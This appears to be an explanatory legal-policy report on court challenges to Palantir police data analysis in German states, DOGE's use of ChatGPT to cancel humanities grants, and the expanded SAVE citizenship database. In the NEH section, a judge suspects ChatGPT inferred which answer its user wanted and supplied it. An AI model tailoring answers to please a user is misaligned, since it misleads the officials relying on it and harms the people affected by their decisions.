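GFF and other organisations supported constitutional complaints against the two laws. A constitutional complaint lets people challenge a statute for violating their fundamental rights. They do not have to prove that the police have searched for them, because such searches are secret. Moini's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (2022), a later complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia, cites the court's established rule that a sufficient probability of being affected is enough. This rule makes it much easier to bring a case early than in American federal courts.

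The court reviewed the complaints only as they concerned the precautionary power, because it held that the challengers had not adequately explained how the danger-averting power might violate their rights. The precautionary power accounted for six out of seven cases in Hesse.

### More intrusion requires a better reason

The case was about the right to informational self-determination, which gives people a say over who uses their personal data and for what. The court derives this right from the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity. The court held that automated analysis interferes with the right of everyone whose data the police include in the analysis, whether or not the software flags them.

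The interference comes partly from the police reusing information they collected for something else. German law already limited reuse to the original purpose or to another purpose important enough that the police could have collected the data for it. But the court held that this limit might not be enough, because the software can also produce new knowledge. It can combine scattered records into something close to a full profile of a person, and it can lead the police to suspect someone wrongly.

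The court agreed with the state governments on a good deal. Preventing serious crime is a legitimate aim, the software helps with it, and no gentler method would find the same leads as effectively. What remained was whether the benefit justified the intrusion, and the court answered with a sliding scale, set out in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023):

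- If the law lets the police analyse almost any data by almost any method, they may do so only to protect something as important as life, limb or liberty. They also need an "identifiable danger", which means that facts already point to a particular threat, though it need not be imminent.
- If the law restricts the data and methods enough to make the intrusion less severe, the police may also act against less serious crimes where there is an identifiable danger. For the most important interests, a lower threshold than an identifiable danger may be enough.
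- If the software reveals no more than officers could realistically have found by hand, only more slowly, the ordinary rule on reusing data may be sufficient.

A parliament can therefore choose between a powerful tool for rare emergencies and a modest one for wider use. Hesse and Hamburg had allowed a powerful tool for wide use. Their laws didn't distinguish suspects from witnesses and other third parties, or limit the kinds of data the police could analyze. They also didn't restrict the methods, so the police could have used self-learning systems or software that predicts how dangerous someone is.

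The police did not have software with all these abilities, but the court held that it must judge what a law permits, even if the technology does not exist yet. The Hague court had taken a similar view of the SyRI law, which allowed deep learning even though the system did not use it. Hamburg had tried to rule out self-learning software by replacing the word "analysis" with "interpretation", but the German court found this too unclear.

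Hesse also argued that its officers were more careful than the law required. They ran a precautionary analysis only when they suspected that someone had already committed a serious crime and they expected similar crimes to follow. The court replied that this practice still didn't require an identifiable danger.

### Why Hamburg's power ended and Hesse's continued

The court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void. It found Hesse's power incompatible with the constitution but, citing its importance for police work there, left it in force until the state passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

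In the meantime, Hesse's police could run a data analysis only if specific facts raised a suspicion that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and if they expected similar crimes that would endanger people's lives and safety or the security of the state. An officer had to justify each analysis in writing. The police had to leave out information from phone surveillance, connection records, bugged homes, undercover officers and similarly intrusive sources.

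Only Hesse, which had used its power thousands of times a year, therefore received a transition period. Voiding its law immediately would have taken away a tool that police were using in investigations. Hamburg had never used its power, so its police lost nothing they were relying on. The conditions also greatly restricted what Hesse could do. Still, the outcome gives a state that expects a challenge some reason to get its system running before the court rules.

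### Hesse's new law and the second complaint

Hesse amended section 25a in 2023 and kept hessenDATA. A group of complainants returned to the court with a complaint dated 21 June 2024 (Singelnstein 2024, *Verfassungsbeschwerde*). According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the new law leaves the police to set essential rules on using the software.

The 2023 judgment gives the state a partial defence. It lets a parliament leave technical and organisational details to the authorities if the parliament itself sets the basic limits on data and methods and requires the authorities to document and publish their rules. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, thinks Hesse left too much to the authorities. Its statement to the court, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth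 and Marx, 2026), criticises the law for leaving the methods open and its terms vague.

Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why parliaments have made so little use of the court's detailed guidance on how to make data analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases to include. Görlitz's explanation is that lawmakers know the standards well, since they cite them in their bills, but try to go as close to the limits as possible.

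The second complaint was still pending in September 2026. Hesse's Palantir licence is due to expire in 2027, according to n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026), so the state may have to replace the software at about the time the court rules on the law.

### North Rhine-Westphalia: a law that the state called a clarification

Police in North Rhine-Westphalia began a trial of Palantir's software in 2020, according to Monroy's *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (2026). The state's parliament gave it a specific legal basis on 13 April 2022. The police therefore had the software for between 15 and 27 months before the law, depending on when in 2020 the trial started. It is less clear how long they used it in real investigations during that time.

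The state maintained that there was no gap and that the new provision clarified the data merging that the police law already permitted. Moini's complaint of 5 October 2022 argued that this description played down an intrusive new power. The provision drew on police files, residents' and vehicle registers, and social media. It shared one trigger with the Hesse law: the police could use it to try to prevent any of a long list of offences without an identifiable danger. The complainants included a Düsseldorf lawyer who represents climate protesters and a journalist who covers them.

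The 2023 judgment considerably weakened North Rhine-Westphalia's position because it held that automated analysis is a separate interference that needs its own justification. A general power to reuse police data was therefore unlikely to be enough. But the state's provision was narrower than Hesse's in one respect, since it prohibited the software from looking for connections in the merged data by statistical methods or on its own. The court might have counted this in the state's favour because limits on methods reduce the intrusion.

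The court never decided the point. North Rhine-Westphalia amended the law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear the complaint, 40 months after Moini filed it. GFF reports this sequence without giving the court's reasons. The most likely reason is that the complaint challenged a version of the law that was no longer in force. In declining the complaint, the court did not approve the new version or find that the police had legal authority during the trial.

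The state and its critics disagree about what the amendment did. According to a motion within the state's Green party, which belongs to the governing coalition, parliament considerably expanded the police's analysis powers after the 2023 judgment rather than restricting them (Grüne NRW).

In November 2026 the state chose the German company Celonis to replace Palantir, under a contract of up to seven years. Monroy reports that Palantir will have received €39 million by the time its contract ends in October 2027. Earlier documents gave autumn 2026 as the end date, so the state may have extended Palantir's contract.

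### Bavaria: a year before the law

Bavaria's police call their version of Gotham VeRA, short for a German phrase meaning "cross-procedure search and analysis platform". In the state's Europe-wide tender in 2021 and 2022, only Palantir offered a finished product that met the requirements. On the day of the 2023 judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised to create a legal basis for VeRA that complied with the ruling. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported that the minister had no date yet for introducing the system.

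According to GFF's *Black box Palantir*, the Bavarian police then used the software for at least a year without any legal basis, and the state created one only after data protection officials objected. DW reports that the software arrived in Bavaria in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a full year of use before the law unless the earlier period was a test. GFF, which represents the challengers, does not distinguish between testing and regular use. But if the police tested VeRA on real people's records, the test could also affect those people's rights.

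Bavaria eventually passed Article 61a of its Police Tasks Act, which allows police to analyze data before a concrete danger exists. By May 2025 the police had used VeRA in about 100 cases, far fewer than Hesse's 14,000 a year. Some of the Bavarian cases concerned property crimes, according to heise's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria*.

GFF filed a complaint for eight people in July 2025, including a defence lawyer, activists and members of a football fan group. The court had not ruled on it by September 2026. That month the interior ministry said it would probably need to extend its Palantir contract by a year when it expires in April 2027, and the ministry has the option to do this up to four times (Bayerische Staatszeitung).

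### Baden-Württemberg: a contract before the law

Baden-Württemberg's police signed a five-year contract with Palantir on 20 March 2025, when the state had no law allowing automated data analysis. Heise's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir* reports that the price offer was about to expire and that the software would otherwise have cost twice as much. The contract costs about €25 million and has no exit clause.

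More than 13,000 people signed a petition against the purchase. In a reply published by the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the interior ministry said that the cabinet had agreed on an analysis platform in September 2024 and parliament had funded it that December. Officials had started drafting the law before they signed the contract. The ministry refused to publish the contract, and an official at a public hearing would not say whether it contained an exit clause.

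Baden-Württemberg's parliament passed the law in November 2025 by 113 votes to 22. Kiara reports in *German state Baden-Württemberg sticks to Palantir contract despite overwhelming opposition* that Green members voted for it despite their unease, partly because the state would otherwise have paid €25 million for software it could not legally use. The Greens governed in a coalition with the conservative CDU, which ran the interior ministry and had not consulted them before signing the Palantir contract.

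In July 2026 the Greens held a ballot of their 26,000 members in the state. Of the roughly 10,400 who voted, 91.7 per cent wanted the state to stop using the software immediately. The state government, led by the Green politician Cem Özdemir, reaffirmed the contract within hours. The party ballot could not cancel the contract, which had no exit clause, so the state would have owed the full price even if it had stopped using the software. The government promised a European replacement by 2030 at the latest, when the contract ends. A year before the ballot, the cabinet had decided not to renew the contract and not to use Palantir's AI products.

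### Does buying or testing count as use?

Baden-Württemberg's ministry argued that it needed a law before using the software, but not before buying it. This is a sound reading of the 2023 judgment, since signing a contract does not involve analysing anyone's data. The state also seems to have waited for the law before using the software. On 17 July 2026, eight months after parliament passed the law, the ministry reported that technicians were still integrating the software and that the police were not yet using it in their work (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Einführung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg*, 2026).

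But the ministry had said it needed to buy the software early because the need was urgent, and almost 16 months later no officer was using it. In hindsight, the state could have waited for its law without leaving the police worse off for long, though it might have paid more.

The defence is weaker for a test that uses real records. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that preparing the data for analysis is itself a serious interference with people's rights. To make searches fast, the police can merge their databases into a permanent pool before they run any analysis, and this pool includes data on victims, witnesses and bystanders. The existing and planned laws set no threshold for adding people's data to the pool and no time limit for keeping it there, which Botta considers enough to make them unconstitutional.

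The Constitutional Court has not adopted this argument. Its 2023 judgment concerned the analysis of stored data and did not rule on data that has been pooled but not searched. If the court followed Botta, an agency would need a law authorizing it to load real records for a test, but could still test with invented ones.

### How an amendment restarts the litigation

A constitutional complaint challenges the specific text of a law, and complainants must normally file it within a year of the law taking effect. If parliament changes the text, they may have to file a new complaint with new arguments. Meanwhile, the police can use the software under the new law. North Rhine-Westphalia's 2022 provision was in force for more than three years, and the court never ruled on it.

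This is not necessarily a trick, since parliaments are supposed to correct faulty laws and a court has little reason to examine a text that nobody applies any more. The Constitutional Court has also encouraged the pattern. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) counts nearly three dozen earlier rulings on the security agencies' data powers in which the court required changes to the law instead of rejecting the method altogether. After the 2023 ruling, the federal government and many states began drafting their own data analysis laws. Hesse's new law authorised the same platform that the court had examined, whereas the Dutch data-sharing law of 2025 left out the neighbourhood fraud checks.

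Hesse's police have used the software since 2017, and complaints about it have been before the constitutional court for most of that time. The first took more than three years to reach a judgment, and the second had been pending for over two years by September 2026.

Replacing Palantir does not restart the litigation in the same way, because the complaints challenge the laws, which don't name a supplier. It also doesn't settle the complainants' main objection. After North Rhine-Westphalia switched to Celonis, Tom Jennissen of the civil rights group Digital Society said the core problem was automated data processing, whichever company supplied it.

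## United States: humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In 2025, two US government employees used the chatbot ChatGPT to help choose humanities grants to cancel. They finished within about three weeks, before anyone had sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) held that the cancellations were unlawful. Her 143-page ruling came on 7 May 2026, 13 months after the grantees got their notices. The employees had long since finished using ChatGPT for this task, so she could only try to reverse the results. In Hesse, by contrast, police have used their data platform for years, so even a late ruling can change how they use it.

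### From a short description to a cancelled grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, books, archives and museum exhibitions. It normally awards grants after a slow review. More than 1,000 outside experts assess over 5,500 applications a year, according to the *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a federation of 81 scholarly organisations and one of the parties challenging the cancellations. NEH's staff and a council of private citizens then make recommendations to the chair, who decides.

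In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "to the maximum extent allowed by law". Other orders covered "gender ideology" and told agency heads to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new cost-cutting office in the Executive Office of the President.

NEH's staff rated each grant's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, covering all grants awarded since President Biden took office. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties and had not previously worked in government or assessed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality".

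Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation in fewer than 120 characters (about 20 words). Fox didn't define DEI and later admitted he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

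One grant description was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in Louisiana in 1873. ChatGPT answered that the film explored an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights", and so related to DEI. Fox copied answers like this into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and used the spreadsheet to pick grants for cancellation. DOGE cancelled the documentary's grant. Fox later testified that he agreed with ChatGPT's answer because the film was "focused on a singular race". NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that he did not think the project was DEI.

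A few words could change ChatGPT's answer, as happened with two projects for veterans. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because the series would recognise their contributions, but no for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas because the programme "focuses on veterans".

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answer Fox wanted and given it. That is possible, though ChatGPT did sometimes answer no. The wording of the question also explains many of the yes answers, because almost any humanities project can be found to relate "at all" to diversity or inclusion.

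However, a "no" from ChatGPT saved few grants. DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. It had marked 1,057 of them as DEI, so at least 340 lost their funding without that label. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. If ChatGPT had answered no every time, DOGE might still have cancelled many of the same grants, but it would have needed other reasons.

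### Who made the decision

By law, the decision belonged to NEH's chair. In an email on 1 April, McDonald asked Fox to spare any project whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the request.

Fox sent the cancellation notices between 1 and 3 April from an email address outside NEH. McDonald had allowed DOGE to put his name on them, but he had not typed the signature. He also did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

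The government argued that DOGE had only advised NEH. McDonald testified that he was "the final decider", but he couldn't explain why some grants had been kept and similar ones cancelled. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions, and the email of 1 April strongly supports that conclusion.

### What the judge knew in 2025

ACLS sued on 1 May 2025 with the American Historical Association (AHA) and the Modern Language Association. The Authors Guild, which represents professional writers, and several grantees sued on 12 May, and McMahon combined the cases.

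The judge granted interim relief on 25 July 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). She found that the cancellations had probably violated the right to free speech, suspended them, and barred the government from committing the money to anything else. But she did not order the government to pay the grantees, and in May 2026 she wrote that they were still without their grants.

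In July, McMahon was not yet persuaded that DOGE had acted without legal authority, because she had seen almost nothing about its role. The government then produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. They did not show who had chosen which grants to cancel or how, and none mentioned ChatGPT.

In December 2025 she ruled that this record was incomplete. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, including the first official evidence of how Fox had used ChatGPT. NEH employees had already told the challengers about AI searches, but these documents contained the prompt and the answers. The challengers asked for judgment in March 2026, relying on these records and sworn testimony, according to AHA's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026).

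### The ruling of May 2026

McMahon found three violations. First, DOGE had no statutory authority over NEH's grants. Congress had given the funding power to NEH's chair, and a presidential order cannot transfer it. The government had also told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was purely advisory, which made it hard to argue that DOGE could cancel grants.

Second, McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government may choose its own message, but NEH's grants support what scholars and writers want to say. The government therefore could not cancel a grant because it disliked the grantee's viewpoint or because a political opponent's administration had awarded it.

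The government replied that it need not subsidise every kind of speech and that a new administration may set new priorities. McMahon agreed that it could set new priorities for future grants, within the law. But Congress had not barred NEH from funding work related to DEI, and had directed it by statute to support projects on American cultural heritage, including the culture of minority and tribal communities.

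The judge's reasoning is more open to dispute where she treats a subject as a viewpoint. DOGE marked a history of whaling and one of Dutch houses in Albany as DEI, though neither obviously expresses an opinion about diversity. She answered that DOGE had cancelled these projects because it believed they expressed one, and that a mistaken belief about someone's views can still be an unlawful reason for punishing them.

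Third, the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. For hundreds of projects, the only reason in the "DEI Rationale" column was that the project concerned a particular race, gender or other protected group. The government must have an exceptionally strong justification for sorting people by race. It said it wanted to reward merit and reduce waste, but it had never compared the projects' merit, and a connection to Black or Jewish history is not evidence of waste.

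### Why ChatGPT's answers counted as the government's own

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief citing invented cases and then blames the chatbot. She held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in an official action, they count as the government's own under the Constitution.

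Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a summary by a law firm that advises grant recipients, calls the decision an important precedent. Other judges may well follow it, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them. The facts were also unusually clear, since Fox deliberately asked ChatGPT about DEI and endorsed several of its answers under oath.

A harder case would be an agency that asks a model to rank grants by quality, without mentioning any group. Suppose the model gives lower scores to projects on Black history, with "limited significance" as the only explanation. Under McMahon's reasoning, the ranking would still be the agency's act. But when a classification does not openly mention race, challengers generally have to prove that officials intended to discriminate, and officials who didn't know about the pattern may not have intended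 to. The challengers therefore could not win on equal protection just by attributing the output to the agency.

ChatGPT made discrimination easier to prove in the NEH case because Fox's spreadsheets contained a written reason for each grant that he marked as DEI. Officials who cancel grants on instinct may leave no such record. The rest of the ruling hardly depends on AI, because DOGE would still have lacked authority, and the reasons would have been just as unlawful, if interns had read the grant descriptions instead.

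### Was it a contract dispute?

The government's most serious defence was that the case was in the wrong court. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims. A grant agreement promises money for a project, so cancelling it can look like a breach of contract.

The U.S. Supreme Court had given this argument some support in two emergency orders in 2025. In the second, about health research grants, Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote. She thought a district court like McMahon's probably could not hear challenges to the cancellations themselves, although it could review the policy behind them.

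McMahon replied that those orders concerned claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions. She was deciding claims that DOGE had violated the Constitution and had no power to act. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear free-speech claims or order an agency to reverse a decision, so under the government's view no court could have given the grantees what they asked for. This is a good argument, but it is also the part of the ruling most vulnerable on appeal, because these grantees wanted the same practical result as the grantees in the Supreme Court's cases. The Authors Guild conceded that the two orders appeared to rule out its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act.

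The defence failed, but it limited what McMahon could order. An order to pay would have looked like enforcing a contract, so she specified that her injunction did not require immediate payment. A grantee that NEH refuses to pay may need to bring a second lawsuit in the Court of Federal Claims.

### An order that came after the AI had finished

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and ordered the government to withdraw the notices. She also barred it from cancelling the same grants again for similar reasons. Because she had certified the Authors Guild's case as a class action, the injunction covered grantees who had never sued.

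The injunction does not restrict the use of ChatGPT. Forbidding Fox to use it would not have helped these grantees, because he had finished using it about four weeks before the first lawsuit. They could hardly have sued earlier, because they first learned of the cancellations from notices that took effect immediately or, in some cases, had already taken effect when they arrived. NEH's chief information officer told one grantee that the agency's staff "didn't realize it was happening".

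Advance notice might have solved this problem, though a faster court would not have. With 30 days' warning, grantees could have asked for an injunction while they still had their funding. According to the notices, "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notification impossible. Cavanaugh gave a different reason for the speed, testifying that DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees could not stall.

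### What restored money can repair

NEH was complying within six weeks of the ruling. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), published on 17 June, NEH told grantees that it was reinstating their awards because of the court order. The government still had almost three weeks to appeal, and no stay was in effect.

Grantees have to apply for reinstatement, and at first they had 30 days to do so. On 25 June, a participant in *NEH Reinstatements* (2026), a forum thread for research administrators, was still asking whether anyone's grant had been restored and how to handle grants whose approved period had run out. Five days later, Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026) described the process as just beginning. It is not clear how much of the $100 million has reached grantees since then.

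For some grantees, late payment would repair most of the damage. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, had received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant before DOGE cancelled the rest. NEH's *Award Reinstatement Instructions* also allow grantees who finished their projects without the money to claim their allowable costs from the cancellation period if they kept records.

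This rule favours people and institutions that could afford to keep working. Someone who stopped for lack of money has few costs to claim and has to start again. NEH's *Reinstatement Assurances Form Instructions* (2026) allow three months to reassemble staff and partners, but some of them may have taken other jobs.

Lost time is harder to replace than lost money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. She said NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university for it. Her grant year was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling. NEH can still pay her, but she may have to arrange another year away from teaching. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society that depended on $30,000 from NEH, and a payment from NEH would not by itself give him a new place there.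 Another grant was for digitising deteriorating tapes of Boston Pops concerts, and paying it now would not recover any recordings that decayed in the meantime.

The ruling also did not help people who might have won new grants. According to the challengers, who relied on accounts from NEH employees, DOGE demanded staff cuts, and about 75 per cent of the agency's workforce received dismissal notices. In July 2025, McMahon had dismissed the claims about lost staff and closed programmes. The ACLS appealed over the closed offices and programmes, and the appeals court scheduled a hearing for 29 May 2026 (ACLS, 2026).

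## United States: the citizenship database that the Supreme Court let run

DOGE had finished using ChatGPT on the humanities grants before anyone could ask a judge to stop it. By contrast, the expanded version of SAVE, the federal system for checking citizenship and immigration status, was still in daily use when Judge Sooknanan cancelled it on 22 June 2026, 396 days after its launch. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) switched it off immediately. The Supreme Court let DHS switch it back on 95 days later, before the appeal was decided and less than six weeks before the midterm elections.

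### Three changes in May 2025

Congress created SAVE in 1986 to check the immigration status of non-citizens who applied for public benefits. States have also used it to check voters since 2005, as Solicitor General D. John Sauer explains in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, the government's request to the Supreme Court. The old version was poorly suited to checking voters because officials could look up only one person at a time and had to enter a number issued by DHS. Election offices often do not know these numbers, and most people born in the United States do not have one.

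In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to systems for verifying voters' citizenship, and told the Social Security Administration to open its databases for the same purpose. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May, and DHS launched the new version on 22 May. Sooknanan (2026), in *Memorandum Opinion*, describes three main changes:

- SAVE now covered people who were citizens by birth.
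- It searched Social Security's master file, which holds names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and citizenship codes. An official could therefore look someone up by Social Security number, or by just its last four digits.
- Officials could upload a list of people and check them all in one search.

With these changes, a state could check its whole voter roll. According to Sauer, the new version handled more than a million requests a day.

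SAVE's matching software compares entries in one database with entries in another and applies fixed rules to the result. It does not use machine learning. It makes mistakes mainly because some of the records are out of date.

### How the system flags a citizen

Suppose a woman moves to the United States for a job and gets a Social Security number. The Social Security Administration codes her record B, for a "legal alien" who may work. Years later she becomes a citizen and registers to vote. She does not have to tell Social Security about her new status until she needs a replacement card or claims a benefit, so her record is still coded B.

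Her state uploads a spreadsheet of voters to SAVE that includes her name, date of birth and the last four digits of her Social Security number. SAVE passes the data to Social Security, whose software finds her record, reports that all three match, and sends DHS her full Social Security number and citizenship code. If the code were A, for a US citizen, SAVE would report that to the state and the check would end, but her code is B, which makes her a potential non-citizen.

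The next step depends on whether SAVE has her DHS number. If the state supplied it, or Social Security has it on file, the software checks 16 more federal systems. If these do not confirm that she is a citizen, a DHS analyst searches by hand and has a good chance of finding her naturalisation record. Without the number, the automated search stops, and SAVE prompts the state to resubmit her case with the number, which the state probably does not have. Under the standard agreement with DHS, the state must contact her for proof of citizenship.

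In Texas, voters who received such a letter had 30 days to reply. If the letter goes to an old address, the woman can lose her registration without knowing that anyone doubted her citizenship. Voters also cannot always correct the record in advance. The *Order* (2026) of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, mentions a naturalised voter in Virginia who tried and failed to update their Social Security record before the November 2025 elections.

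### Wrong flags in Texas

Texas finished checking its voters in October 2025. In Travis County, a quarter of the people whom SAVE had flagged as non-citizens had already proved their citizenship. Sooknanan noted that Texas did not dispute this finding. The share of mistaken flags there may be higher, because some of the others may also have been citizens.

A quarter of SAVE's flags could be wrong even if it was right about nearly every voter it checked. Suppose a county has 100,000 registered voters, six of whom are not citizens, and SAVE flags those six along with two naturalised citizens whose records are out of date. It is right about 99,998 people, but two of its eight flags are wrong. Since nearly all registered voters are citizens, even a few outdated records can account for a large share of the flags. Those records belong to people who got their Social Security numbers before they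 became citizens, so most of the voters wrongly flagged are naturalised citizens.

A citizen who is wrongly flagged could be investigated for a crime, not just asked for documents. Voting as a non-citizen is a federal crime, and Texas said that if it deemed someone a non-citizen and they had voted, it would refer them to the state's attorney general for investigation.

Before the June ruling, states had used the new version to check more than 67 million registered voters, mostly in Republican-led states, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*. The site, founded by the Democratic lawyer Marc Elias, reports that SAVE flagged thousands of people, many of whom turned out to be eligible citizens.

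### What the agencies' own documents said

In internal privacy assessments from July and September 2025, DHS staff described the changes to SAVE as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. They also warned that "shortfalls in data accuracy" in the Social Security records could produce incomplete or false results. The Social Security Administration warned that its citizenship data, though good enough for its own programmes, might not be current if another agency used it later.

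By July the new version had been running for about two months. DHS did not stop it or publish the notice that the Act requires, although the department had published eight such notices about SAVE and related systems since 2001.

The League of Women Voters, which registers voters and campaigns for voting rights, sued with several of its state branches and the privacy group EPIC. EPIC's post *Homeland Security Citizenship Data Lawsuit* gives the filing date as 30 September 2025. At the hearing on interim relief, the government would not say whether the Privacy Act applied to the changes, but it conceded that if the Act did apply, the changes were large enough to require a notice. The government later issued notices inviting public comment, but the new version was to take effect before anyone could comment.

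These documents are strong evidence that DHS knew of a legal problem and carried on. They do not prove that the system was unlawful, because officials can be wrong about the law. Another statute may also have permitted what the Privacy Act forbade, and the Supreme Court later took that view.

### From refusal to vacatur

Sooknanan doubted that the new version was lawful, but on 17 November 2025 she refused interim relief because the challengers had not shown irreparable harm. By her final judgment, the challengers had sworn statements from four naturalised citizens whom Texas had asked to prove their citizenship after a SAVE check. Two sent their documents and stayed on the roll. Texas cancelled the registrations of the other two, one of whom found out only afterwards.

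The government suggested that the League, after losing in November, had sought out affected people and signed them up as members. Sooknanan replied that there was no evidence of this and that, even if true, it would make no difference. Nobody disputed what had happened to the four voters.

On 22 June 2026 she held that the system broke the law in several ways. The Social Security Act makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential. The Privacy Act bars agencies from sharing personal records without consent, with limited exceptions, such as for a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected them. People had given Social Security their details to get a number, not to have their right to vote checked. She also found that the agencies had skipped the required notice and adopted the system arbitrarily. She vacated the new version, which cancelled it for every state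 and every purpose, including checks on people applying for benefits.

### A settlement in Florida

DHS soon faced a second court order. Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio had been suing the department in a federal court in Florida since before the overhaul. They complained that they could not use the old SAVE to answer most of their questions about people's citizenship. Texas had brought a similar case. So states as well as the White House were demanding a better system.

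On 28 November 2025, 11 days after Sooknanan refused to suspend the new version, DHS settled with the four states. It promised that SAVE would keep accepting full Social Security numbers and bulk uploads. The Florida court approved the settlement and kept the power to enforce it.

When Sooknanan vacated the new version, DHS could no longer keep that promise. On 7 July 2026 the Florida court ordered DHS to "immediately comply" by restoring the four states' access. DHS had objected to the order, but it then restored some of the features for those states only. The League joined the Florida case and appealed.

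Neither trial court outranks the other, so DHS had to choose how to reconcile their orders. If Sooknanan was right, the department had promised the states something it had no legal power to provide, and a settlement could not give it that power. Still, the settlement got part of the system running again within about two weeks of her ruling. The voters and privacy groups who objected to the system were not involved in negotiating the settlement.

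### The government's case

Sauer's main argument about the voters was that states, not SAVE, decide who may vote. SAVE shows a state whether the federal government can confirm that someone is a citizen. The state chooses to use the system, contacts the voter, and decides whether to cancel a registration. In his view, if Texas struck a citizen off the roll, Texas caused the harm. He also argued that SAVE "never definitively asserts" that anyone is not a citizen.

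The federal and state roles were separate, and Texas could have given people longer than 30 days or checked its own records first. But under the standard agreement, states are to ask for proof whenever SAVE returns anything other than "U.S. citizen". Voters could not opt out of the system, although states used it voluntarily. The appeals court thought it predictable that states would act on a response they had requested. It also noted that in July 2026 Trump had publicly told states to remove all ineligible voters immediately.

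Some of SAVE's answers, such as "Lawful Permanent Resident", mean that a person is a non-citizen. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that SAVE never calls anyone a non-citizen. Texas also told one of the four voters in a letter that SAVE records showed the person was not a United States citizen.

The government had a stronger argument about its statutory authority. The 1986 law requires a verification system available to all states. A 1996 immigration law requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship for a lawful purpose, and federal election law requires states to keep their voter rolls accurate. The old version of the system could not give an answer for many voters. Sauer argued that a duty to answer implies the power to look up the answer, and that Social Security's records were a sensible place to look.

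Sauer also argued that the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule did not apply. The rule covers only records obtained or maintained under laws passed on or after 1 October 1990, and the agency collects Social Security numbers under a much older law. But the government had not made this argument before Sooknanan's judgment, which weakened its case in the appeals court.

### Two courts disagree about a stay

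The D.C. Circuit refused a stay on 4 September by two votes to one. The majority did not want to grant emergency relief based on a late argument that no court had yet examined properly. Sooknanan had invited the government to file a motion asking her to consider the argument, but the government went straight to the appeals court. The majority added that the government's case was not strong enough even with the argument included. Judge Katsas dissented, saying he would have excused the delay and thought the system was probably lawful.

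DHS asked the Supreme Court for a stay four days later. The Court received written arguments from both sides and granted it on 25 September, 17 days after the application. The vote was 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*.

The majority explained the stay in an unsigned opinion. It agreed that the League could probably sue, but concluded that the 1996 law probably overrides the privacy statutes. That law forbids any agency or official to "prohibit, or in any way restrict" the exchange of citizenship information with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. If the privacy statutes still applied, the Court reasoned, an official whom DHS asked for the data would break one law by sharing it and another by refusing, which Congress was unlikely to have wanted. The majority also cited DHS's duty to answer states' questions, which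 seemed to anticipate a system like the new SAVE.

Justice Jackson, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, argued that the 1996 law stops agencies and officials from putting up their own barriers, but does not override a statute in which Congress itself makes a record confidential. The majority called this distinction illusory, because an official who cites a privacy statute to refuse a request is also restricting the exchange of information.

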